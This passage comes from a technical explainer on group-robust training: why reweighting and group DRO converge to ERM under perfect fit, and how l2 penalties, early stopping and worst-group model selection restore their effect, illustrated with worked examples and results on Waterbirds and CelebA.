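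| Gradient steps | Boundary under ERM | Boundary under reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| one million | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| one billion | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| one trillion | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After a million steps, both models classify every training example correctly, and each has reduced its own training loss to about 0.000006. Yet the ERM boundary is much closer to the minority example, so it would misclassify more new minority examples that fall to the right of −1.

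This slow convergence is a general result of the theory. Soudry and colleagues found that the training loss falls as 1/t, while the distance between the direction and its limit shrinks only as 1/log t. They gave this as a reason to keep training after the loss is tiny, because the margin may still be improving. In group-robust training, it means that the weights can keep influencing the model long after the loss has almost vanished.

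### Weights that change during training

The results for fixed weights do not cover group DRO, whose weights depend on the current losses. Zhai and colleagues extended them with two more theorems about linear models with linearly independent inputs.

One result assumes only that no example's weight tends to zero. It shows that if the training loss goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges, that direction is the max-margin one. The other assumes that every weight converges to a positive value, and shows that the training loss goes to zero and that, for the logistic loss, the direction converges. Together they imply that group DRO converges to the same direction as ERM whenever its weights converge to positive values.

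Under the logistic loss, the group weights may not settle. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, so the accumulated loss grows like log t. If all of one group's examples lie far from the boundary, its loss falls faster than 1/t and its accumulated loss levels off. That group's share of the weight would then shrink slowly towards zero, which violates the assumptions of both theorems. The classifier would probably reach the same limit anyway, since such a group contains no support vectors, and if its lower weight let its loss catch up with the other groups' losses, its weight would rise again.

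Experiments can only partly settle whether the weights meet the theorems' conditions. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), which tests a variant of group DRO, the weights rose for minority groups and fell for majority groups during training. This result is compatible with those conditions if the falling weights level off above zero, but a finite run cannot show that they do.

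Zhai and colleagues repeated the six-image experiment with the logistic loss for 10 million epochs. The group DRO weights again converged, but even in this small linear problem, the three models did not reach the limit in the theorem. The loss became so small that the computer rounded it to zero, so the gradient vanished and training stopped. At that point, the normalized parameters from reweighting and group DRO were each about 0.06 away from those from ERM, an angle of roughly 3.5 degrees.

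### Weights still matter when the model cannot fit everything

All of these results depend on a perfect fit. Suppose the same photograph appears twice in the training data with opposite labels, weighted 3 and 1. The weighted logistic loss is lowest when the model gives the first label a probability of 75%. Swapping the weights reverses the prediction, and further training does not remove the effect.

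Xu and colleagues proved a general version for linear models. They split the data into the largest part that a linear boundary can separate and the remainder. On the remainder, the weighted loss has a single finite minimizer, which depends on the weights, and gradient descent converges to it. On the separable part, the direction again converges to a limit that does not depend on the weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting for models too small to fit all of their data, where the choice of weights still affects the final classifier.

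### Very wide networks

An extremely wide neural network can behave almost like a linear model. With enough units in each layer, the network can fit the data by changing each parameter only slightly. Over such small changes, its output is close to a linear function of the change in its parameters.

Zhai and colleagues used this approximation to extend their squared-loss result to wide, fully connected networks. The span argument still works when the input is replaced by the gradient of the network's output at the start of training. They proved that a network trained by ERM and one trained by group DRO from the same starting point produce arbitrarily close outputs on any test input of bounded size, if training lasts long enough and the layers are wide enough. The remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as the inverse fourth root of the width.

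The theorem assumes that the group DRO weights converge to positive values, that the learning rate is small, and that the activation function is smooth, which rules out the ReLU units in ResNet50. It also assumes an unusual initialization, in which the output layer's parameters, apart from the intercept, start at zero. Zhai and colleagues added this condition to repair a flaw they found in an earlier proof that a wide network stays close to its linear approximation. But it makes the initial gradient zero for every earlier layer, so the linear approximation trains only the output layer, on top of fixed random features. The theorem therefore covers networks that learn almost no new features, whereas fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet50 can change its features throughout.

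The approach breaks down for the logistic loss without a penalty, because the loss approaches zero only if the parameters grow without limit, while the linear approximation holds only if they stay near their starting point. This growth does no harm in a linear model, where the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters never changes. In a network, that gradient grows with the parameters, and the gap between the network and its approximation becomes unbounded. Zhai and colleagues therefore prove a result for wide networks with the logistic loss only when a penalty keeps the parameters finite.

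Xu and colleagues proved a weaker result for nonlinear networks. They studied networks without intercepts, whose output scales up with their parameters, trained with a penalty that shrinks to zero. For any bounded positive weights on the training examples, the trained network's margin, measured after normalizing the parameters, converges to the largest possible margin. However, two networks can have the same margin and still disagree about new examples.

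Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, studied a medical version of the problem, where the weights come from patients' outcomes and the labels are the treatments they received. For very wide nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, whose features change during training, positive weights leave the limiting max-margin problem unchanged. But the weights can affect the path of training and, if the problem has several solutions, which one the network reaches, so they can still affect its predictions in the limit.

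### How much this explains on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues explained their results with the zero-loss argument. It explains the results on CelebA and MultiNLI but not on Waterbirds, where group DRO gained 17 points over ERM even though both models classified every training example correctly.

The Waterbirds gain doesn't contradict the theorems, because the experiment meets few of their conditions. ResNet50 is neither linear nor a near-linear wide network. Training used cross-entropy on small random batches, with momentum and a small ℓ2 penalty, and stopped after about 11,000 steps. The theorems concern the limit of infinite training, and in the one-dimensional example, ERM and reweighting still differed substantially after a billion steps.

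But a slow approach to the limit cannot easily explain why Waterbirds gained and CelebA did not. Although the CelebA models took nearly six times as many steps, progress at small learning rates depends on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. That product is about 11 for Waterbirds and 6.4 for CelebA, so by this measure the CelebA models trained for less time and the weights should have kept more of their influence. The comparison is not conclusive, because convergence also depends on how wide a margin the data allow, which can differ between the datasets. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect the weights to lose all their effect on CelebA after so little training.

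The identical results on CelebA may instead have arisen because both methods learned to rely on gender early in training and never moved far from that solution. The theorems would then describe the right outcome but not how it came about. The MultiNLI runs are also hard to link to the theorems because they used AdamW, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimizers such as Adam have a different implicit bias from gradient descent.

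An experiment on early training suggests how reweighting the loss could produce a gain like the one on Waterbirds. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. With the standard loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

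A simplified model of training treats each example's features as free parameters and uses the squared loss. The time this model needs to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to how strongly that distinction appears in the labels. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, the model learns to separate the common classes about √R times sooner. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size remove most of this delay. Weighted and unweighted training still reach the same end state, so the model explains only an early benefit from weighting.

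In a real network, learning in a different order could produce different features, and the difference might last. On Waterbirds, group DRO's balanced sampling gives the 56 images of waterbirds on land a large influence from the first epoch, before the network relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues' standard runs on Waterbirds ended after 300 epochs, so they cannot show whether the resulting gain would fade with longer training, as the weights' influence did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, or whether the two methods had reached permanently different solutions.

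## How do a strong penalty and an early stop restore the effect, and how strong must they be?

The theorems on reweighting and group DRO apply to models that fit every training example and continue training indefinitely. Sagawa and colleagues report that a strong ℓ2 penalty prevents perfect training accuracy and substantially reduces each group's generalization gap. They report the same two effects for early stopping, which also ends training early.

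A rare group needs both a low training loss and a small generalization gap. When some training loss has to remain, ERM leaves most of it with the rare groups, while group DRO spreads it more evenly. But a low training loss on waterbirds on land helps little if the model achieves it by memorizing 56 photographs. A smaller generalization gap lets good performance on a group's training examples carry over to new ones.

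### A penalty on two training examples

A problem solvable by hand shows how the penalty and the weights interact. A linear model has two training inputs of length 1, at right angles to each other. Both have the target 1, and the loss on each is half the squared difference between prediction and target. One input represents a majority group with 90% of the data and the other a minority group with 10%, so ERM gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

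Because the inputs are at right angles, the model can change its prediction for one without affecting the other. Adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² and setting the gradient to zero gives a separate prediction for each input:

prediction = q / (q + μ)

where q is the input's weight. Without a penalty, both predictions are exactly 1 for any positive weights. With a penalty, they fall short of 1, and the input with less weight falls further short.

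| Penalty μ | Majority, ERM weights | Minority, ERM weights | Either group, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Group DRO with the same penalty gives the same predictions as equal weights, because the two groups are alike in everything except size.

At μ = 0.001, the choice of group weights changes the minority prediction by less than 0.01. At μ = 0.1, the minority prediction is 0.50 under ERM and 0.83 with equal weights. ERM gives a loss of 0.125 on the minority group and 0.005 on the majority, while equal weights give 0.014 on each. At μ = 10, the penalty is so strong that all predictions are close to zero. The choice of weights therefore matters most in between, when the penalty is about as large as the group weights. In this example, the gap between the two minority predictions is widest at μ ≈ 0.22,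 where ERM gives 0.31 and equal weights give 0.69.

These numbers depend on the size of the inputs. If both inputs are ten times as long, the formula becomes 100q / (100q + μ), and a penalty of 10 gives the predictions of 0.90 and 0.50 that a penalty of 0.1 gave before. A coefficient is strong or weak only relative to the scale of the features and the weight of the smallest group. In a deep network, we don't know in advance what the scale of the features will be or how it will change during training. Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty ten times larger on Waterbirds than on CelebA because the smaller value controlled overfitting on CelebA but not on Waterbirds.

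### New data from the same two groups

The example so far has only training data, on which a penalty makes every prediction worse. The penalty can help only if the model would otherwise fit something that does not carry over to new data.

Suppose the targets in each group vary randomly around 1 with a variance of 0.2, and the training set has nine examples of the majority input and one of the minority input. For each group, the model predicts the average training target multiplied by the factor in the table above. The expected generalization gap is that factor times the variance, divided by the number of training examples in the group. Without a penalty, the gap is 0.2 for the minority and 0.022 for the majority. The minority's gap is nine times as large because the model copies the noise in the single minority example, while the noise in the majority examples partly averages out.

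The table follows the minority group.

| Training | Training loss | Generalization gap | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, any weights | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| μ = 0.1, ERM weights | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| μ = 0.1, equal weights | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Under ERM weights, the penalty halves the minority group's gap between training and test loss but raises its training loss by more than the gap falls, so the group does worse on new data than it did without a penalty. With equal weights, the penalty shrinks the gap less but leaves very little training loss, and the minority group does better. Equal weights without the penalty change nothing. Sagawa and colleagues found the same ordering in their strong-penalty runs on Waterbirds, where the penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy and raised group DRO's.

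The gain here is small, even though the noise variance of 0.2 is the one at which μ = 0.1 is the best penalty for the reweighted model. If the variance were below about 0.09, the reweighted model would do better on the minority group with no penalty. The right penalty strength therefore depends on how much of what the model learns from a rare group is noise, which cannot be determined from the training data alone.

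The example also has no spurious attribute. Its two inputs have nothing in common, so a poor fit only lowers the minority prediction from 1 to 0.5, and a classifier that used the sign of the prediction would still be right. On Waterbirds, every group shares the same background features. Under ERM, a network whose parameters have to stay small can reduce its average loss more by relying on the background than by learning to recognize 56 unusual birds, and this reliance pushes waterbirds on land towards the wrong label. The example explains why the minority group keeps a higher loss, but the very low accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured also require a shared, misleading feature.

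Nobody can calculate the gap this way in large networks, but one can measure it. In *STaR-DRO*, the tenfold increase in weight decay that lowered every group's validation loss also brought the groups closer together. Their losses ranged from about 0.22 to 0.34 before and from 0.21 to 0.29 after. The paper describes this as roughly halving the spread, though on these rounded figures the reduction is one third. Nearly all of the reduction came from the groups with the highest loss.

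### How much training loss has to remain

Zhai and colleagues proved a theorem that the penalty must be strong. Their penalty, (μ/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖², pulls the parameters towards their values at the start of training, θ(0), whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. The two penalties are the same in the two-input example, where the model starts at zero, but they differ in a pretrained network.

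For a linear model with fixed example weights, the penalized problem has an exact solution. The weights appear in that solution, as q does in the formula above, so reweighting and ERM generally reach different models under any positive penalty. The theorems limit how different the two models can be.

Theorem 6 covers the squared loss and very wide, fully connected networks with a smooth activation function. Suppose a penalized network, trained with group DRO or any other reweighting method, eventually keeps its average training loss below ε. Then on any test input of length at most 1, its output and that of an unpenalized ERM network with the same starting point differ by an amount of order √ε, plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. Unlike the theorem for unpenalized wide networks, this result does not require the group weights to settle, because the penalty by itself makes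 training converge.

In the linear case, the square root comes from the squared training errors. The gradients of the loss and the penalty both keep the total change in the parameters within the span of the inputs. The unpenalized model is the only model such a change can produce that fits every example, so a penalized model can differ from it only through its remaining training errors. If there are n examples with average loss ε, the squares of these errors add up to 2nε. The distance between the two sets of parameters is then at most √(2nε) divided by the smallest singular value of the inputs, which is close to zero when some inputs are nearly combinations of others. In the two-input example, with μ = 0.001 and ERM weights, the average loss is 0.000025, and the bound and the actual distance are both 0.01.

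This calculation also shows why the theorem cannot give a threshold for a real dataset. The bound grows with the number of examples. With the 4,795 examples in Waterbirds and an average loss of 0.0001, √(2nε) is already 0.98, almost the whole distance between a prediction of 0 and a target of 1. A single photograph could account for nearly all of that error, so a penalized model with a seemingly negligible average loss can still predict quite differently on a few rare examples.

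Theorem 9, the counterpart for the logistic loss, compares the penalized network to the max-margin classifier of the network's linear approximation, which does not depend on the weights. If the penalized network's training loss falls below some ε less than 1/4, the two give the same label to every test input that the max-margin classifier scores above C/√(−log 2ε) in absolute value, where C is a constant. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining inputs, which are closest to the boundary.

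The threshold falls very slowly as the training loss shrinks. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the threshold by about a third, and halving it would require a loss of about 0.00000008. Under the logistic loss, a model can therefore have a small training loss and still label some inputs differently from the max-margin classifier. If examples from rare groups tend to lie close to the boundary, the weights could still change how the model labels them. That would fit the gain on Waterbirds without strong regularization, although the theorem describes much simpler networks than ResNet50.

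Both theorems show that a penalized robust method can differ substantially from ERM only if the penalty leaves a noticeable training loss. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that the difference is an improvement. Zhai and colleagues make the same point about the linear solution, where any benefit may depend on the choice of weights.

### The test with a weak and a strong penalty

To illustrate Theorem 6, Zhai and colleagues repeated their six-image experiment with a penalty added, again using the squared loss. With μ = 0.1, the training loss of ERM, reweighting and group DRO still went to zero, and their parameters converged to the same point. With μ = 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods ended with different parameters.

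The loss cannot reach exactly zero under any positive penalty, but with μ = 0.1 it evidently became too small to matter. The same penalty had a large effect in the two-input example, and the size of the inputs probably explains the difference. In the run without a penalty, the fitted parameters had a length of about 0.63, so the model could predict 1 only on an input at least about 1.6 long. If the targets were 1 and −1, or 1 and 0, at least one digit image must have been that long, although the theorems assume inputs no longer than 1.

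The experiment compared the models' parameters, not their accuracy, so it shows that a strong penalty lets the weights affect the trained model but not that any of the three models classifies new digits better. It also tested only two penalties, a hundredfold apart, so it can't show how strong the penalty must be before the methods begin to differ.

Zhai and colleagues say their theorems justify Sagawa and colleagues' observation that strong regularization preserves worst-group accuracy but significantly lowers training accuracy. However, with the strong penalty, group DRO's average training accuracy fell from 100% to 95.0% on CelebA but only to 99.1% on Waterbirds. The theorems concern the training loss, which can remain well above zero while the model classifies almost everything correctly, so training accuracy below 100% is at most a rough sign that the penalty is strong enough.

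### The same example with an early stop

Early stopping also leaves some training loss, because it interrupts training before the fit is complete. In the two-input example, suppose gradient descent starts from zero with no penalty and takes very small steps. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The prediction for an input with weight q is then

prediction = 1 − exp(−qt)

so an input with nine times the weight reaches any given level of fit nine times sooner.

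| Stopping time t | Majority, ERM weights | Minority, ERM weights | Either group, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At t = 5, ERM has almost finished fitting the majority and has barely started on the minority, whereas equal weights have brought both groups to 0.92. By t = 100, the difference is gone. The weights affect how quickly each group's loss falls but not where it ends, so they influence the model only if training stops early. With the noisy targets from before, stopping at t = 5 leaves the minority group with a loss on new data of 0.30 under ERM weights and 0.19 under equal weights, compared with 0.20 when training runs to the end.

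Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derived the same two formulas for least squares in general, with q replaced by how strongly the inputs vary in a given direction. They proved that stopping at time t = 1/λ gives an expected squared error in the parameters at most 1.69 times that of a penalty of strength λ. When λ and t are each set to their best values and the errors are averaged over possible true parameters, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

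But no exchange rate between t and λ makes the match exact. Under ERM weights, at the paired settings μ = 0.1 and t = 10, the minority's prediction is 0.50 with the penalty and 0.63 with the early stop. Ali and colleagues also showed that the early-stopped model is the exact solution of a penalized problem in which each direction has its own penalty. By their formula, stopping at t = 5 in the two-input example under ERM weights is equivalent to a penalty of 0.010 on the majority direction and 0.154 on the minority direction. With equal weights, the penalty is 0.045 on both.

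An early stop therefore restricts the minority group about 15 times as much as the majority under ERM, whereas an ℓ2 penalty has the same coefficient for both. This could be one reason early stopping hurt ERM's rare groups more than the strong penalty did on both Waterbirds and CelebA. However, the experiments did not match the two methods in strength, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

In least squares, an ℓ2 penalty and early stopping are largely substitutes. According to *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), stopping early helps when the penalty is below its best value, bringing the error to about the level the best penalty would give, but gives no further improvement once the penalty reaches that value. This analysis covers error over the whole distribution, so one regularizer may not make the other redundant for the worst group, whose best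 penalty can be different.

### Which distinctions a network learns first

In the two-input example, only the weight of an input determines how quickly the model fits it. The simplified model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis is closer to a neural network because it learns each example's features as free parameters, along with an output layer. As before, each common class has R times as many examples as each rare class.

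The model must learn to distinguish common classes from each other, common classes from rare ones, and rare classes from each other. Each distinction corresponds to a pattern in the table of labels, and the pattern's singular value σ measures its strength. The singular values are √R, √((R+1)/2) and 1, respectively. If the parameters start out very small, the model learns almost nothing about each distinction at first, then learns it abruptly at a time proportional to 1/σ.

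Reweighting multiplies each singular value σ by an effective weight λ, which changes the learning time to 1/(σλ). The table gives the learning times under the square-root weights, in the model's units, when common classes are ten times as large as rare ones.

| Distinction | Standard loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Between common classes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare | 0.43 | 0.34 |
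| Between rare classes | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A run that stops at 0.5 with the standard loss can detect that an example belongs to a rare class but not which one. A run that stops at 0.35 with the reweighted loss has learned all three distinctions. If both continue past 1.0, they end in the same state.

Under the standard loss, the last distinction the model learns takes 3.2 times as long as the first at an imbalance ratio of 10, and 10 times as long at a ratio of 100. With reweighting, it never takes more than about 1.4 times as long, however severe the imbalance. A reweighted model can therefore stop early, once it has learned enough about the common classes, and that will also be a good time to stop for the rare ones, whereas under the standard loss no single stopping time suits both until training is nearly complete.

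By the same formula, the usual weights, which are inversely proportional to class size, would overcorrect, and the model would learn to tell the rare classes apart √R times sooner than the common ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that earlier experiments had also found square-root weights to be robust.

Their experiment on four MNIST digits supports the predicted order. Under the standard loss, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, to separate common from rare digits by step 150, and to tell the rare digits apart by step 183. This order disappeared when the loss weights were inversely proportional to class size. The timing did not match the model, which predicts that separating common from rare classes takes only 1.35 times as long as telling the common classes apart. In the experiment, it took almost four times as long.

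Reweighting also made accuracy on the rare digits rise much earlier on test images. It sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination that Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried, but the size of the benefit varied. When 0 and 1 were rare and 2 and 3 were common, the reweighted network classified the rare digits correctly from the start, but it took longer when the roles were reversed, probably because 2 and 3 are harder to tell apart.

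These results concern rare classes, not spurious attributes. A rare digit has its own label, so the network must learn to distinguish it sooner or later. Waterbirds on land have the same label as the far more numerous waterbirds on water and the same background as the landbirds on land. A network can fit most of the waterbirds without learning anything that helps with those on land, and can then memorize the 56 images of waterbirds on land. The model with free features cannot represent this situation, because it has no inputs and therefore no background to rely on. It supports the idea that reweighting changes what a network learns early, but how far that carries over to spurious attributes is an open question. Zhao and Thrampoulidis list losses other than the squared loss, and behaviour on test data, as future work for their theory.

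### Why early stopping is harder to analyse

An ℓ2 penalty limits the size of the trained model's parameters. If the loss is convex, the penalized objective has a single solution that does not depend on the learning rate or the starting point, as long as training converges. One can train until the group losses settle and then see how the remaining loss is divided among the groups. For neural networks the solution is not unique, but the group losses can still settle.

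Early stopping cuts training short, so the result depends on everything that affects training speed: the learning rate, the optimizer, the starting parameters and the order in which the network learns its features. Sagawa and colleagues say that early stopping is hard to study rigorously, partly because the group losses have not stabilized when training ends. Zhai and colleagues, whose theorems exclude early stopping, say it is not a universal solution. They cite two large benchmark studies in which robust methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

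Early stopping also complicates group DRO, because its group weights need time to adapt. One epoch on Waterbirds is about 38 updates. If one group's loss stayed 1.0 above another's throughout that epoch, a step size of 0.01 would raise its weight relative to the other's by a factor of only about 1.5, and a step size of 0.001 would raise it by 4%. In a run this short, most of the difference between group DRO and ERM probably comes from sampling the groups equally, not from finding the worst group. With a strong penalty and a long run, the loss-based weights have time to take effect.

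Early stopping and an ℓ2 penalty also match less closely for classification. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the path of models that gradient descent passes through with the path produced by varying the strength of an ℓ2 penalty. For convex and smooth losses, they paired each model on one path with a model on the other so that the ratio of their weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415 and the angle between the vectors is at most 45 degrees. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, two linear classifiers 45 degrees apart would classify a quarter of them differently. For overparameterized logistic regression, the distance between the two paths shrinks to zero in one common situation, but in the worst case it grows without limit.

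Wu and colleagues also gave a reason for stopping early that has nothing to do with groups. They studied linear models trained on noisy labels with more features than training examples, so that the model can fit every label, including the wrong ones. With a suitable stopping time, the model's loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the training set grows. If training continues indefinitely, that loss grows to infinity, because the model becomes ever more confident in predictions that are sometimes wrong.

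They also found that, for a broad class of problems, the number of training examples an early-stopped model needs grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy, while any model that fits all of its training labels needs exponentially many. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, both the loss and the error rate on new data were low at a well-chosen stopping time and rose once the model began to fit every label. The smaller generalization gap prevents this kind of damage, but the analysis treats the data as a single population and does not show that a rare group benefits as much as a common one.

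The proof does not show how to find the right stopping time, because that time depends on the true parameters that generated the data, which are unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a guarantee for perfectly tuned early stopping. Theory is no further along for deep networks. According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), rigorous analysis of implicit regularization, which includes early stopping, generally covers only simple settings.

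## Which regularization works in practice, and how is its strength chosen?

No formula gives the right penalty or stopping time for a deep network, so researchers train the same model under several settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. They usually choose the stopping epoch the same way, by comparing this accuracy after each epoch.

This procedure uses group information even when training does not. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* compares many methods, some of which train without group labels, but selects every method's final checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) studied the related problem of predicting well on data from an unseen source and argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a model selection strategy.

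### Average accuracy as the criterion

Suppose a stronger penalty raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 85% but lowers accuracy on landbirds on land by half a point. In a validation set with the training proportions, these groups would make up 1.2% and 73% of the images. The change would add 0.29 points to average accuracy and subtract 0.36, so a search based on average accuracy would reject the stronger penalty. The actual Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so the two groups make up about 11% and 39% of it, and the same change would add 2.8 points and subtract 0.2.

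Test results that *Elastic Representation* collects from earlier studies suggest how much the criterion can matter. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 / 97.1 | 45.0 / 94.8 | 58.2 / 92.2 |
| Reweighting | 88.0 / 95.1 | 83.3 / 92.9 | not reported |
| Group DRO | 86.7 / 93.2 | 86.3 / 90.5 | 69.4 / 89.6 |

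CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or not. Its spurious attributes are mentions of demographic identities, such as religions. Choosing by average accuracy would select ERM on all three datasets, and ERM's worst-group accuracy is 18, 41 and 11 points below the best in each column. These gaps come from test scores of finished methods, not validation scores from a single search, so they only roughly indicate how much worst-group accuracy this choice would lose.

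Worst-group accuracy is a noisier criterion because it depends on the fewest examples. With 100 validation images in the smallest group and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 3.6 points. If 20 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the one with the highest score would appear almost 7 points better than it is. The actual overestimate is smaller because every setting is evaluated on the same images, but a search can still easily pick the wrong one of several close settings.

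*ShakyPrepend* (2026) measures this problem for algorithms that learn to predict well on many groups at once. Tuning on worst-group loss improved that loss with 26,000 training points per run, but with 260 it was unreliable and could produce a larger worst-group loss than tuning on total loss. The paper recommends tuning on the metric that matters when validation data are plentiful, and often on total loss when they are scarce.

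Poor group labels make model selection even harder. On the Follicles dataset, Delzer and Bender found only a fragile link between validation and test scores, even with the true labels of the spurious attribute. With labels from SpRAy, an automatic method for finding spurious features, the link disappeared, and selecting by validation score was little better than picking a model at random. They suggest that SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation. They also found that group DRO worked better in this setting than a method with more hyperparameters, because it needed no extensive grid search.

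### How much of the gain comes from selection

Selecting ERM models by the same rule closes only part of the gap to group DRO. The table's ERM results come from models stopped at their best validation worst-group accuracy. They are 10 points higher on Waterbirds and 4 points higher on CelebA than the ERM results Sagawa and colleagues got under standard settings. The runs also differ in other ways, so these differences only roughly estimate the effect of selection. On CelebA, group DRO is still 41 points ahead.

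Selection can only choose among the models that training produces. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) includes a method that gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss, regardless of group. The paper compares 21 strengths of this weighting on data from the WILDS benchmark and keeps the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The selected model had a mean test accuracy of 89.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%. Worst-group accuracy was used only to choose the strength of the weighting, since the stopping epoch was the one with the lowest mean loss.

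When a method already produces robust models, removing group labels from model selection can reduce worst-group accuracy only slightly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* presents a method that uses a small reference set to reweight the training data. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with group labels for both the reference set and model selection, and 89.3% with neither. The version without group labels used the whole validation set as its reference and selected by mean validation accuracy. The paper attributes its result to a validation set that is representative of the test data. In the Waterbirds validation set, the background also no longer predicts the label, so mean accuracy penalizes a model that relies on the background. CelebA's validation set keeps roughly the training mixture, so selecting without group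 labels would be much less safe there.

A result from DomainBed isolates the effect of the data used for model selection. This testbed, built by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, trains models on several sources, or domains, and tests them on another. According to *SAND-mask* (2021), group DRO averaged 64.8% over seven datasets when the validation data came from the training domains, and 67.9% when they came from the test domain. Almost all of the difference came from two datasets that gained about nine points each, and no other dataset gained more than three. Validation data from the test domain are not available in practice, so the higher figure is an upper reference point and not a fair estimate.

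### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) makes use of the harm that regularization does to ERM. The method is for cases where group labels are too expensive to collect for the training data and are available, at most, for a much smaller validation set. It first trains a model by ERM with regularization, including early stopping, and identifies the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with those examples weighted more heavily.

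The first stage needs regularization because a model that fits every training example makes no training errors, which leaves nothing to upweight and reduces the second stage to ordinary ERM. A model stopped early has its highest error rates on the rare groups. In the one-epoch ERM run on Waterbirds, for example, the 52 misclassified waterbirds on land are the images a second model needs to upweight, and the first model identifies them without group labels.

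The method still needs a stopping epoch for the first model and a weight for its errors. Stopping too late leaves few examples to upweight, while stopping too early mixes the rare groups with ordinary examples that the model has not learned yet. As with the penalty in the Waterbirds calculation, if the validation data have the training proportions, a search on average accuracy favours a weight close to 1, which makes the second stage nearly the same as ERM. A small group-labelled validation set can prevent this, so the method still needs group labels for selection, though not for training.

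### Learning the robustness parameter

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, try to replace part of the search with a training procedure. They use a softer form of group DRO in which the opponent chooses the group weights q to maximize

Σ_g q_g L_g − (η/2)‖q − 1/G‖²

where G is the number of groups. The robustness parameter η, which is not the step size from the original algorithm, penalizes weights that are far from equal. With two groups, the higher-loss group gets an extra weight of (difference in losses)/(2η) on top of its half, up to a maximum total of 1. If the losses are 0.2 and 1.2, this group's weight is 1 at η = 1, 0.75 at η = 2 and 0.55 at η = 10. Setting η to zero gives ordinary group DRO, and a very large η gives equal weights.

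Regularization still matters here, because for any positive η the weights return to equality as the losses vanish.

Shen and colleagues solve two nested problems. The inner one fits the network's last layer to the training data for fixed features and η. The outer one adjusts the features and η to reduce the worst-group loss on a group-labelled validation set. The weight decay coefficient λ stays fixed in this formulation, so the procedure tunes how far the group weights may move but not how strongly to regularize the model.

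They tested the approach on data where the rare group changes between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, no blond men wear glasses in the training and validation images, but all of them do in the test images. Worst-group accuracy was 59.2% with ordinary group DRO and 77.0% with the nested version. A further variant also protects against changes within a group by perturbing each example's features. It reached 82.8% when the procedure learned both η and the size of the perturbations, and 82.1% when a grid search set them. On the other two datasets, the learned and searched versions differed by only half a point, well within the variation between runs.

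Learning the parameters therefore saves training runs but does not clearly improve accuracy over a search. The improvement over ordinary group DRO probably comes from the outer problem, which trains the features on validation data. Comparisons with methods that use the validation set only for model selection are therefore not quite even.

Their theory covers the choice of both λ and η for linear models on fixed features. The bound on worst-group loss for new data includes a term that grows with λ + η and another proportional to 1/(λη n), where n is the size of the smallest training group. Too much regularization biases the model, and too little makes it depend too heavily on the particular examples in the smallest group. If we ignore constants and the bound's other terms, the sum of these two terms is smallest when λ and η both equal n^(−1/3), which is 0.26 for the 56 waterbirds on land and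 0.09 for the 1,387 blond men.

This agrees in direction with Sagawa and colleagues, who needed a penalty ten times larger on Waterbirds than on CelebA. The numbers from the bound mean little, because it omits constants that depend on the data and the scale of the features. Another term in the bound grows with the number of tuned parameters and shrinks with the size of the smallest validation group, so a search over more settings needs more rare validation examples.

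### Regularization without a robust objective

In the original experiments, strong regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. Two 2025 papers report gains from regularization without a robust objective, or suggest that such gains are possible, but neither penalizes the model the way the original experiments did.

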